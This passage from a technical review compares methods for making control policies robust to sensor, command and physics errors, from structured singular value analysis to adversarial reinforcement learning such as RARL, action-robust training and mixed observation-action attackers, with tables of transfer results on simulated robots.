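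Robustness to sensor errors also does not imply robustness to action errors. A policy that ignores its sensors is immune to false readings, but it cannot correct anything. A less extreme example is a vehicle whose position changes at each step by the commanded amount, with a policy that commands −0.01 times the measured position. A constant sensor error of 0.1 eventually displaces the vehicle by 0.1. A constant command error of 0.1 eventually displaces it by 10, because the policy's correction balances the error only at that distance. The small L that limits the effect of sensor errors here makes the vehicle more vulnerable to command errors.

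### The structured singular value

The structured singular value, μ, addresses the satellite's problem by measuring tolerance of several errors at once. The engineer first separates the uncertain parts from the rest of the system and collects their errors in a matrix Δ. If the errors affect separate channels, Δ is diagonal. A second matrix, M, describes how a signal injected at each uncertain part returns to all of them after passing through the vehicle and controller. The system reaches the edge of stability when a signal can sustain itself around this loop, which happens when det(I − MΔ) = 0. The definition is

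μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

The size of Δ is the largest amplification it can produce, which for a diagonal Δ is its largest entry. A large μ means that a small error can destabilize the system. M varies with frequency, and the system is stable for all allowed errors up to size 1 exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

Morari and Kraus illustrate the definition with a matrix whose rows are (2, 2) and (−1, −1). For separate errors δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is 1 − 2δ₁ + δ₂. If only one error is present, the determinant reaches zero when δ₁ = 0.5 or δ₂ = −1. Together, errors of 1/3 and −1/3 are enough, so μ = 3. If Δ could also have off-diagonal entries, so that an error in one channel affected the other, a size of 0.316 would be enough. In this example, ignoring the structure of Δ therefore slightly underestimates the error the system can tolerate,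 while considering each channel separately overestimates it.

For the satellite, the determinant at zero frequency is 1 + d₁ + d₂ + 101d₁d₂, the last coefficient of the earlier polynomial. This gives μ = √101, or about 10.05, so the joint tolerance, 1/μ, is 9.95%.

Δ can include errors in sensors, commands and physical properties such as mass, as well as in actuators, so μ can handle combinations across all three stages of the control loop. It can also cover performance as well as stability if the performance target is treated as one more uncertain part. Morari and Kraus use a distillation column, a chemical process with two inputs, to show why including performance is useful. Under one controller, the peak μ is 0.52 for stability but 5.77 when the performance target is included. Errors of +20% and −20% in the inputs leave the column stable, but its outputs respond poorly.

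These guarantees apply only to a linear model and to the errors that the designer included. The designer also has to decide how large an error to allow in each channel, so μ doesn't settle how to compare attack sizes across channels. If an attacker adds an arbitrary signal unrelated to the one already in the channel, that signal counts as an outside disturbance, and the analysis gives an upper bound on how far its effect can grow.

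Calculating μ exactly is difficult in general, so engineers use an upper bound. They multiply M by a scaling matrix D on one side and its inverse on the other, which amounts to changing the units of each channel. This leaves μ unchanged but can lower the ordinary measure of amplification, which serves as the bound. In the two-by-two example, dividing the first channel's signals by √2 lowers the bound from 3.16 to 3, the exact value of μ.

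Engineers commonly use DK-iteration to design a controller with a low μ. They hold D fixed and find the best controller K, then hold K fixed and find the best D, and repeat. For the distillation column, μ fell from 5.77 with the original controller to 1.18, 1.03 and 1.02 over three rounds. The procedure often works well, but it may miss the best combination of K and D.

### Finding the controller by adversarial training

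DK-iteration normally requires the system's equations. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) replaced the equations with a simulator that accepts inputs and returns trajectories. Its method adapts RARL, which was inspired by H∞ control, the branch of control theory that limits the worst-case amplification of disturbances.

The controller and the adversary are both linear rules that read the state x. The adversary's signals, h, enter through the uncertain channels and as an outside disturbance. For a fixed D, the controller tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the expected sum over time of

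xᵀQx + uᵀ(R + D²)u − γ²hᵀ diag(D², I)h

The matrices Q and R weight state errors and commands in the cost. The last term penalizes the adversary for the size of its signals, in place of a fixed attack budget. Lowering γ reduces this penalty, so a controller that still keeps the cost finite is more robust.

To find the best controller for a given D, the algorithm estimates the current controller's worst-case amplification from simulated inputs and outputs. It sets γ slightly above this estimate, solves the game to get a controller with lower amplification, and repeats with a new γ. Within each game, it trains the adversary to its best response before every controller update, because updating both at once can fail. To improve D, it raises and lowers each scaling slightly, measures the amplification each time, and moves D in the direction that reduces it.

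Keivan and colleagues tested the algorithm on two masses joined by a spring, with a separate force command for each mass and 25% uncertainty in each command. After five rounds, the upper bound on μ was within 2% of the value from DK-iteration with known equations. This took roughly 2,500 controller updates and 25 minutes on a laptop, much longer than the standard method takes. The algorithm must start from a controller that already stabilises the system, and there is no proof that it converges.

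The experiment shows that adversarial training can come close to the best joint tolerance in a small linear system when the designer specifies the uncertain channels correctly. It doesn't measure transfer to an unseen channel, because the adversary acted on both command channels during training.

*Model-Free μ-Synthesis* (2024) searches directly for a controller with a lower worst-case value, without an adversary and using only simulator evaluations. In some cases its two search methods outperform DK-iteration. Under certain assumptions they provably converge to a stationary point, where small changes to the controller bring no first-order improvement, although a better controller may exist elsewhere.

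## Training against forces, testing on changed mass and friction

Keivan and colleagues took their adversary from RARL, a method for neural policies. The claim that robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to others also comes from RARL. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an attacker that pushed on their bodies. They then changed the robots' mass and friction without retraining them, and the robots performed better than those trained without an attacker. Forces, mass and friction all belong to the dynamics stage, so this is transfer to a new channel at the same stage.

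### Modelling errors as extra forces

Pinto and colleagues wanted robots to handle conditions that differ from training, for example to walk on ice after training on carpet. They couldn't feasibly list every such difference, so they treated all of them as extra forces on the robot's body.

A cart on a level track shows how this works. If the cart has mass m and the motor pushes with force a, then m·dv/dt = a. Suppose the real cart has mass m′ instead. It moves exactly as the original cart would if someone added the force

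f = −(1 − m/m′)a

A cart 25% heavier than expected accelerates as if an extra force f = −0.2a were added to the motor's force a. A policy that withstands every push of up to a fifth of the motor's force therefore also withstands the extra mass. Higher friction likewise acts as an extra force against the direction of motion at the point of contact.

RARL trains two networks, the policy π and an attacker ν. At each step both observe the true state, the policy chooses an action and the attacker chooses a force. The policy receives the reward rₜ and the attacker receives −rₜ, which makes the game zero-sum. The policy tries to maximise, and the attacker to minimise,

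R(π, ν) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}]

Ideally, training ends at an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Solving for the equilibrium exactly is too expensive, so RARL approximates it by alternating:

1. Hold the attacker fixed, run both networks in the simulator, and update the policy for a set number of iterations.
2. Hold the policy fixed and update the attacker in the same way.
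3. Repeat.

The policy and the attacker both learn with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that also limits the size of each update. The attacker has to keep learning because the policy could overfit to a fixed attacker's pushes. The attacker's maximum force also matters, since a very strong attacker makes learning unstable.

The designer chooses where the attacker may push. The attacker pushes the centre of a pole balanced on a cart, the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, the single foot of Hopper, and both feet of Walker2D.

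Nothing guarantees that the alternation reaches an equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites later work in which RARL was unstable even on linear systems with quadratic costs.

### What the RARL tests measured

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, with and without the attacker. In one test, they froze each policy and trained a new attacker against it. The RARL policies did better, as one would expect, since they had trained against similar attackers.

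The other tests varied the mass of the pole (normally 4.89) or of the torso in HalfCheetah (6.36), Hopper (3.53) and Walker2D (3.53). They also varied friction for these three robots, and mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. The RARL policies kept more of their reward than the ordinary policies across the range of masses and in most combinations of mass and friction. When friction changed, the reward of the ordinary policies fell sharply, more than that of the RARL policies. The results appear only as graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

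The only table of scores is for undisturbed physics. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2D, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for the best ordinary policies. On Hopper, RARL scored 3,590 and the ordinary policy 3,614. The conference version by Pinto and colleagues adds the four-legged Ant, on which RARL scored 5,482 and the ordinary policy 5,299. Averaged over all seeds, RARL also did better on every legged task without disturbances. Some of its lead under changed mass may therefore reflect better training in general, though this wouldn't explain why the ordinary policies' scores fell so much more when friction changed.

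Some of the tests also resemble the training more closely than "changed physics" suggests. HalfCheetah's attacker could push on the torso, whose mass the experimenters later changed. Hopper's attacker learned to push the foot upwards while it was on the ground, which reduces friction, so Hopper had already trained in conditions similar to a slippery floor. Hopper's mass test differs more from its training, because the attacker pushed only on the foot and the experimenters changed the mass of the torso.

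No policy in the study trained on varied masses or friction, so there is no trained-for score from which to calculate a transferred fraction.

### Attacking the commands instead

RARL needs a simulator that lets the attacker push on chosen body parts. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, removed this requirement by letting the attacker interfere with the policy's commands. They defined two versions, both with a strength α between 0 and 1:

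- In the probabilistic version, the attacker takes over with probability α at each step. The robot executes the policy's action a with probability 1 − α and the attacker's action ā otherwise.
- In the noisy version, the robot always executes a mixture of the two, (1 − α)a + αā.

Tessler and colleagues compare the first version to sudden pushes and the second to a constant interfering force, such as extra weight.

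Each version amounts to a change in the transition law. In the probabilistic version, the next state follows

(1 − α)P(s′ | s, a) + αP(s′ | s, ā)

and in the noisy version it follows P(s′ | s, (1 − α)a + αā). Tessler and colleagues prove for the probabilistic version that the best policy against the attacker is also the best policy against the worst transition law of this form. The set of laws is restricted, because the attacker can only cause movements that some permitted command would have caused anyway.

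The restriction is tight enough to exclude a cart that is 20% lighter when commands run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.1. In the noisy version, the executed command can be anything from 0.9a − 0.1 to 0.9a + 0.1. A cart that is 25% heavier responds as if the command were 0.8a, which is always within this range. A cart that is 20% lighter responds as if the command were 1.25a, which is within the range only while a is between −0.29 and 0.29. At full power, it accelerates faster than any permitted command could make the original cart accelerate. The probabilistic version covers neither cart, because it leaves at least 90% of the probability on the original movement, whereas a different mass changes the movement at every step.

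The experiments used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy using a critic. On Hopper, Tessler and colleagues trained each configuration from five seeds and evaluated it over 100 episodes with no attacker, at masses not seen in training. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in settings could drastically alter its results. The probabilistic version outperformed the noisy one on Hopper, although its set of laws does not include changes in mass.

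They then fixed the settings and moved to other simulated robots, varying the mass and also replacing some commands with random ones. This test is fairer because they had chosen the settings using results on Hopper at the changed masses. In most tasks both versions beat ordinary DDPG, with and without disturbances. An exception was the pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG, possibly because the attacker was too strong for the task. These results are also presented as graphs.

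In a further experiment, Tessler and colleagues collected the training data without interference and used the attacker only to calculate the updates. The probabilistic version lost its advantage, but the noisy version kept most of its own. The noisy version's gain may therefore come largely from a smoothing effect on learning rather than from practice at resisting interference.

*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which trains policies against changes in the simulator's parameters, included the probabilistic version of the method in some of its comparisons and found that it lacked robustness.

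### Perturbing parameters, states and readings

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, attacked more than one part of the loop. They write the system as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ; m) + v,  oₜ = g(sₜ) + w

where m stands for physical parameters such as mass, friction and inertia, and o is the observation. The attacker can change m, move the state itself by v, or falsify the observation by w. All changes must be physically plausible. Parameters stay between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, and an altered state must be one the robot could really be in, with possible joint angles and velocities.

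The attacker here is not a trained network. It calculates the gradient of a loss with respect to the quantity under attack and takes a step in that direction:

δ = ε∇ₛη

where η is the loss and ε sets the strength. Image attacks often keep only the sign of each component of the gradient, so that every pixel changes by the same amount. Mandlekar and colleagues kept the full gradient, because the entries of a robot's state have different units and a fixed step could be tiny for one and huge for another. Each time step receives a perturbation with probability φ. Training starts with a low φ and raises it gradually, since policies that faced frequent attacks from the start had trouble converging.

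Mandlekar and colleagues report that their training made policies for the pole, HalfCheetah, Hopper and a walker more resistant to changes in both dynamics and observations. Training can include all three kinds of perturbation, so a policy's success against one kind counts as transfer only if the policy trained without that kind.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect robustness. For a linear system under an LQR controller, they derive a lower bound on how far the system's equations can change before some states become unreachable. The bound is higher when control takes less effort, so they propose comparing policies by control effort. However, the distance being bounded depends only on the system's equations, not on the controller, so the comparison is at best a heuristic for neural policies.

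### Overfitting to one attacker

A policy may learn to beat the attacker it trained against rather than attacks in general. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an attacker controls the wind. If the attacker always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. When the wind stops or comes from the south, the lean may topple the robot. Adding randomness to the attacker's force doesn't help much, because the robot then learns that the wind cancels out on average, without learning that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

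To fix this, they train the policy against several attackers, each starting from different random weights. At the start of every episode, the program picks one attacker at random, and the others don't learn from that episode. If the policy overfits to one attacker, another can get more reward by pushing differently.

The attackers altered the policy's commands, as in Tessler's noisy version, but by simple addition. The commands ranged from −1 to 1, and an attacker could add or subtract up to 0.25. On the cart, this would imitate masses from 0.8 to 1.33 times the normal value.

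Vinitsky and colleagues first tested their policies against attackers from other training runs. A policy trained with one attacker scored well against that attacker but very badly against an attacker from any other seed, although the channel and the budget were the same. It therefore failed at the nearest kind of transfer, to a new attack pattern on a trained channel. Policies trained with three attackers generally withstood the attackers from other runs. Weaker attackers could also explain that result, so the tests on changed physics are important supporting evidence.

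Those tests used PPO and ten seeds. For Hopper, the validation set scaled the torso's mass and all friction by factors of 0.7 to 1.3. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the factors were 0.5 to 1.5 for mass and 0.1 to 0.9 for friction. The held-out set had eight further tasks, with the highest friction on some body parts and the lowest on others. The study also trained policies by domain randomisation, which draws a new mass and friction from the validation ranges for every episode. This provides a score for policies trained on changes in mass and friction, which the RARL study lacks. The table gives mean rewards.

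| Robot and test set | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
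| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On Hopper's validation set, the transferred fraction from one attacker is (1,094 − 1,182) / (2,662 − 1,182) = −0.06, so training against false commands gave no protection against changed physics. With three attackers, the fraction is 0.58. On Ant, the fractions are 0.03 and 0.24, but the gap between the baseline and trained-for scores is only 6% of the baseline, so these fractions are less reliable. On HalfCheetah, the fraction is meaningless because the trained-for score is below the baseline. Domain randomisation failed there because the policy specialised in the lowest friction values and did worse on the rest. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

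The validation fractions may be slightly too high, because Vinitsky and colleagues used the validation set to choose training settings. The held-out set avoids this problem, but the controllers trained with domain randomisation had not been trained on its uneven friction either, so it provides no score for a controller trained on the conditions being tested. On Hopper's held-out set, training against three attackers achieved 97% of the gain from domain randomisation, and training against one achieved 38%, although training against one had not helped on the validation set.

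On Hopper, held-out reward rose as the number of attackers increased to three and then tended to fall, perhaps because each attacker had less data to learn from. The study doesn't establish why a population works better than a single attacker.

A single attacker's poor results conflict with the RARL results. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the results differ because RARL's attacker pushed at hand-picked points. If so, RARL's controllers transferred in large part because a designer already knew roughly which disturbances would matter.

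### Choosing the perturbations in advance

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) raises another objection to adversarial training based on that dependence on the designer. It points out that RARL, action-robust training, Mandlekar's method and the attacker populations all assume a well-chosen set of perturbations. The paper proposes a method meant to produce a robust policy even when the set is so wide that the attacker can pick unrealistically hard conditions.

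Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that their method needs only the number α and no list of perturbations. But choosing to attack the commands is still a choice of perturbations, as the example of the lighter cart shows, and they acknowledge that the method cannot handle every kind of worst case. Pinto and colleagues likewise replaced a list of physical parameters with a list of places to push. This makes the designer's job easier, since one force can stand in for many modelling errors, but the designer must still guess which parts of the loop will go wrong.

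### Newer ways to train against false commands

Two recent methods keep the attack on the commands and change how training chooses its strength or direction.

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, started from a problem with Tessler's noisy version. An attacker with α = 0.2 made policies hold up better in most tasks when the mass changed, but it clearly lowered their undisturbed reward on Hopper and HalfCheetah. An attacker with α = 0.01 left undisturbed reward intact but gave less robustness. Their method, A2P, therefore adjusts the strength during training, based on the distance between the policy's action and the attacker's. By the published formula, the attack becomes stronger when this distance falls below its recent average and weaker when it rises above it. (The accompanying text describes the opposite,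 weakening the attack when the two actions are close.)

Liu and colleagues added A2P to soft actor-critic and trained on Hopper, a walker, HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, with five seeds each. They tested the policies on 121 combinations of mass and friction per task, averaging 160 results for each combination. They report that A2P beat both ordinary soft actor-critic and a version with a fixed-strength attacker on all four robots, most clearly on Hopper and the walker. They show the scores only as shaded grids and did not train any policy on varied physics, so the transferred fraction can't be calculated from these results either.

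Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, dispensed with the attacker network. They train a second critic that estimates future reward on the assumption that someone will make the worst possible change to every later command:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ)]

Here a′ is the policy's next action and δ is the change to it, which the program finds by following the critic's gradient. The policy learns from a weighted mixture of this pessimistic estimate and the ordinary one. The minimisation increased the PPO version's training time on Walker2D from 1.60 to 3.05 hours for the same number of steps.

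The tests used at least ten seeds. The table compares ordinary PPO, PPO trained with random noise on its commands, and the new method, OA-PPO. The "worst-case" column uses an attack that minimises the output of a pessimistic critic trained separately for each policy.

| Robot | Training | No attack | Random noise | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 1,473 |
| Hopper | PPO with noise | 3,108 | 2,951 | 1,773 |
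| Hopper | OA-PPO | 3,413 | 3,379 | 2,575 |
| Walker2D | PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 1,319 |
| Walker2D | PPO with noise | 4,366 | 4,393 | 899 |
| Walker2D | OA-PPO | 4,705 | 4,650 | 1,936 |
| Ant | PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | −114 |
| Ant | PPO with noise | 2,760 | 2,387 | 58 |
| Ant | OA-PPO | 3,135 | 2,588 | 523 |

All of these attacks alter the commands, so the table only covers transfer between attack patterns on one channel. With OA-PPO's score as the trained-for score, the transferred fraction from random noise to the worst-case attack is 0.27 on Hopper, 0.27 on Ant and −0.68 on Walker2D. The Hopper value is the most reliable because the standard errors on the other two robots are large compared with the gaps. In the other direction, OA-PPO beat the noise-trained policies even under random noise.

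Nie and colleagues also retested Tessler's two versions, reporting whichever scored higher. On Hopper, the method scored 2,381 under a moderately strong attack, compared with 1,110 for undefended TD3, a successor of DDPG. But on HalfCheetah it scored only 1,461 with no attack at all, compared with 9,745 for TD3. Tessler and colleagues had found that their training usually improved undisturbed performance. The two studies used different implementations, so the conflict may reflect how sensitive these methods are to their settings.

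The numerical evidence that OA-PPO resists false commands is thus stronger than that for the earlier methods. OA-PPO wasn't tested on changes in mass or friction, so we don't know whether it also transfers better to those.

### Why this direction is favourable

Most of the transfer found in these studies is from training against forces or false commands to testing on changed physics, and there are good reasons to expect it. Mass and friction affect the robot through forces, which an attacker acting on the body or motors can partly imitate. The policy also still receives true sensor readings, which it can use to correct the robot's movement. Finally, the experimenter sets the mass or friction for a whole episode, whereas a learned attacker can time each push to cause a fall.

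None of these advantages applies to false sensor readings. A drone controller trained with RARL failed when attackers falsified sensors that it had not encountered in training, and the Lipschitz guarantee provides very little protection for a policy whose actions change sharply with small changes in its input.

Liu and colleagues report one small test of this harder direction. They took A2P policies for Hopper, which had trained only against false commands, and attacked their observations. At the best setting, the mean reward fell from 3,043 to 2,621, a loss of 14%. With one parameter of the method set to zero, it fell from 2,678 to 1,590, a loss of 41%. They do not state how strong the observation attack was, and they did not test a policy trained without an attacker, so an ordinary soft actor-critic policy might have lost as little as the better A2P policy.

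## Sensor-trained and actuator-trained policies tested on each other's attacks

Liu and colleagues had no undefended policy to compare with, so they could not tell how much their false-command training helped against false observations. Erdem and Üre (2025) ran a fuller test in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They trained some policies against false observations and others against false commands, then tested each on the other's attack. Erdem's doctoral thesis, *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), adds scores for undefended policies. Both works build on training methods that other researchers had developed separately for each type of attack.

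### Training against false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, extended the Markov decision process to cover sensor attacks. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an attacker ν, which replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s). The policy acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one:

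a ~ π(· | ν(s)),  s′ ~ P(· | s, a)

In the experiments with simulated robots, B(s) contains every state in which each entry, after rescaling to comparable units, is within ε of its true value.

This change removes some properties of the ordinary process, including the guarantee that some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the attacker always shows the policy a wrong state. The policy that would be best without an attacker earns no reward, while one that picks actions at random earns some. They also prove that there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

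However, they can bound the harm by how much the policy's actions change when the state is falsified:

largest loss of value ≤ α × max over s and ŝ ∈ B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times that reward, but a policy can lose at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01, and it is mainly useful for suggesting what training should penalise.

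A PPO policy draws each command from a normal distribution with mean μ(s). For a single command with standard deviation σ, the smoothness penalty is

½ × sum over visited states s of max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ²

At each visited state, the training algorithm searches for the false state that changes the command most, then uses a penalty to reduce that change. Like a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the penalty limits how steeply the command can change, but only around states that the policy visits.

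The table compares ordinary PPO, PPO attacked during half of its training steps, and PPO with the penalty. The last column gives the lowest score under five observation attacks.

| Robot | Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 733 |
| Hopper | PPO with attacks | 174 | 42 |
| Hopper | PPO with penalty | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2D | PPO | 4,620 | 914 |
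| Walker2D | PPO with attacks | −11 | −12 |
| Walker2D | PPO with penalty | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | PPO with attacks | 234 | 98 |
| Humanoid | PPO with penalty | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Just attacking the policy during training ruined its performance, even without an attacker. The penalty helped on all three robots, although Hopper still lost more than half its reward. The choice of test attack also made a big difference. The penalised Hopper policy kept its full score under an attack guided by the value estimates from training, but fell to 1,403 under one that learned new estimates for the finished policy. All these attacks changed only observations, so the results don't show how the policies would handle false commands.

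*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that smoothness methods were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Four of the researchers who developed the penalty later alternated between training the policy and training an attacker that perturbs its observations, as RARL does with an attacker that applies forces. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes this method, ATLA, which Erdem and Üre used for the policies they trained against observation attacks.

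### Training against false commands

Most research on robust reinforcement learning concerns false observations, and Nie and colleagues describe false commands as less explored. Besides Tessler's method, an early example of work on false commands is *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020). It uses Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad. One command controls the main engine and another controls the side engines, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

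The attack starts from the policy's command and follows a gradient towards commands to which the policy assigns low probability, on the assumption that these are bad. Once the command stops changing, the attack reduces the change to fit a budget of 1. This is a large budget, since subtracting 1 from a full-power command switches the main engine off. Tan and colleagues measured the size of the change either as L₁, the sum of the changes to the two commands, or as L₂, the square root of the summed squares. The L₂ version is stronger because it allows changes of 0.71 to both commands at once, or 1.41 in total.

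They trained seven PPO policies against each version and report mean rewards on a scale where a score below 1 means the craft crashed or flew away.

| Trained against | No attack | L₁ attack | L₂ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.21 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| L₁ attack | 2.21 | 2.39 | not tested |
| L₂ attack | 1.74 | not tested | 2.00 |

Tan and colleagues tested each policy only without an attack and under the attack it had trained on. They did not test policies trained on one version of the attack against the other version, and they list transferability as future work. The L₂-trained policies did better with the attacker than without it, so they may have learned to rely on its interference.

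### One attacker for both stages

Erdem and Üre combine the two kinds of attack in one zero-sum game. A single attacker sees the true state and produces two sets of numbers between −1 and 1, x for the readings and y for the commands. The policy receives the false state s̃ and the motors receive the false command ã:

s̃ₜ = sₜ(1 + κx),  ãₜ = aₜ + ηy

Here aₜ is the policy's response to s̃ₜ. Setting η to 0 gives a pure observation attack, and setting κ to 0 gives a pure action attack.

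With κ = 0.05, the attacker can change each reading by up to 5%. With η = 0.05, it can shift each command by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Equal values of κ and η don't make the attacks equally strong, and Erdem and Üre call for a common measure. Because the observation attack multiplies each reading, it leaves a reading of zero unchanged and can't imitate a constant sensor bias.

The simplest attacker for this game is a network with one output for each reading and one for each command. Erdem and Üre found that it relies heavily on changing the observations, although κ and η are separate limits and it could use both in full. All its outputs learn from the policy's total loss, which doesn't separate the damage done by each change. At the sizes used here, false readings do far more harm than false commands, so the attacker probably learns to exploit them first. It also chooses the false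 command without accounting for how its false reading will change the policy's action. As a result, the policy gets little useful practice against false commands.

Erdem and Üre's alternative, ASA-PPO, gives the attacker's network two output branches. The first produces the false readings and feeds them into the second, which produces the change to the command, so the attacker can coordinate the two. The policy and the attacker take turns learning, as in RARL. During training, Erdem and Üre average the log probabilities of the two branches to give them equal weight. However, averaging halves both terms, so it cannot correct an imbalance by itself. Any better balance more likely comes from the link between the branches.

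*Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) had already used an attacker that alters both stages. The attacker learns one direction in which to push the policy's behaviour, and separate functions convert that direction into a false state or a false command.

### The cross-test

Erdem and Üre used three simulated tasks, each scored from 0 to about 1,000. In PendulumSwingup, the policy swings a pendulum upright and keeps it there. In FingerSpin, a robot finger keeps a hinged object turning, and in CheetahRun, a two-legged robot runs as fast as it can. They trained each kind of policy with five random seeds and five attack sizes from 0.05 to 0.25, then tested the median policy over 20 episodes.

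The table gives scores for attacks of size 0.05 in the first two tasks and 0.10 in CheetahRun. The noise-trained policy was trained with random noise on both observations and commands. A dash means no score is available. The thesis reports the action-trained policies' scores under observation attack only as percentage changes from the observation-trained policy's score, so those scores in the table are calculated from the percentages.

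| Attack | Task | Plain PPO | Noise-trained | Observation-trained | Action-trained | Naively mixed | ASA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pendulum | 933 | 760 | 929 | 930 | 926 | 932 |
| None | Finger | 931 | 873 | 975 | 917 | 961 | 886 |
| None | Cheetah | 919 | 827 | 909 | 921 | 906 | 908 |
| Observation | Pendulum | 885 | – | 925 | 873 | 679 | 932 |
| Observation | Finger | 507 | – | 979 | 19 | 806 | 833 |
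| Observation | Cheetah | 507–580 | – | 878 | 255 | 833 | 868 |
| Naive mixed | Pendulum | – | 734 | 913 | 197 | 920 | – |
| Naive mixed | Finger | – | 249 | 486 | 31 | 877 | – |
| Naive mixed | Cheetah | – | 731 | 787 | 593 | 906 | – |
| ASA mixed | Pendulum | – | 193 | 441 | 793 | – | 922 |
| ASA mixed | Finger | – | 15 | 12 | 17 | – | 798 |
| ASA mixed | Cheetah | – | 518 | 720 | 880 | – | 915 |

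### From false commands to false observations

Erdem and Üre conclude that robustness to action attacks does not imply robustness to observation attacks. Their percentages compare each policy only with the one trained on the test attack. In FingerSpin under observation attacks, the action-trained policy scored 98% less than the observation-trained one, but this figure alone can't show whether action training failed to help or made the policy worse.

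Plain PPO scored 507, so action training lowered the score. The transferred fraction is (19 − 507) / (979 − 507) = −1.03, so the loss from action training was about as large as the gain from observation training. In CheetahRun, where the baseline is uncertain, the fraction is between −0.7 and −1.1. In PendulumSwingup it is −0.3, but the attack hardly affected plain PPO, and a difference of 12 points over 20 episodes could easily be chance.

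However, the harm did not occur in every case. The next table shows how the result depends on the size of the training attack. The scores for the action-trained policies are again calculated.

| Task and size of observation attack | Plain PPO | Trained on | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 0.10 | 450 | Observations | 598 | 920 | 911 | 817 | 410 |
| Pendulum, 0.10 | 450 | Actions | 311 | 570 | 426 | 922 | 925 |
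| Finger, 0.05 | 507 | Observations | 979 | 968 | 48 | 569 | 558 |
| Finger, 0.05 | 507 | Actions | 19 | 791 | 152 | 32 | 65 |
| Cheetah, 0.10 | 507–580 | Observations | 902 | 878 | 835 | 868 | 874 |
| Cheetah, 0.10 | 507–580 | Actions | 628 | 255 | 118 | 161 | 267 |

Ten of the 15 policies trained against action attacks scored below plain PPO under false observations. But on the pendulum, the two trained against the strongest action attacks did as well as the policy trained against false observations, a transferred fraction of 1.0. Training against action attacks can therefore protect against false observations, though on two of the three tasks it usually made the policy more vulnerable.

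The earlier argument about steep policies may explain this result. A policy that has to overcome false commands benefits from correcting even small deviations strongly, so it also reacts strongly when a sensor shows a deviation that isn't there. Zhang's penalty instead favours commands that change little with the readings. Computing the penalty for each trained policy would test this explanation, but Erdem and Üre did not report doing so.

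Part of the harm may also come from policies facing an unfamiliar attacker. The two works describe swapping one trained attacker for another, and don't mention training a new one against each tested policy. Vinitsky and colleagues found that policies could fail against an attacker from a different training run, even on the same channel. Similarly, in FingerSpin, the policy trained against observation attacks of size 0.15 scored only 48 against the weaker attack of size 0.05, far below plain PPO. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues also found that policies trained at one fixed attack size did poorly against much smaller attacks. But such collapses were much rarer among the observation-trained policies, so a change of attacker probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

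### From false observations to false commands

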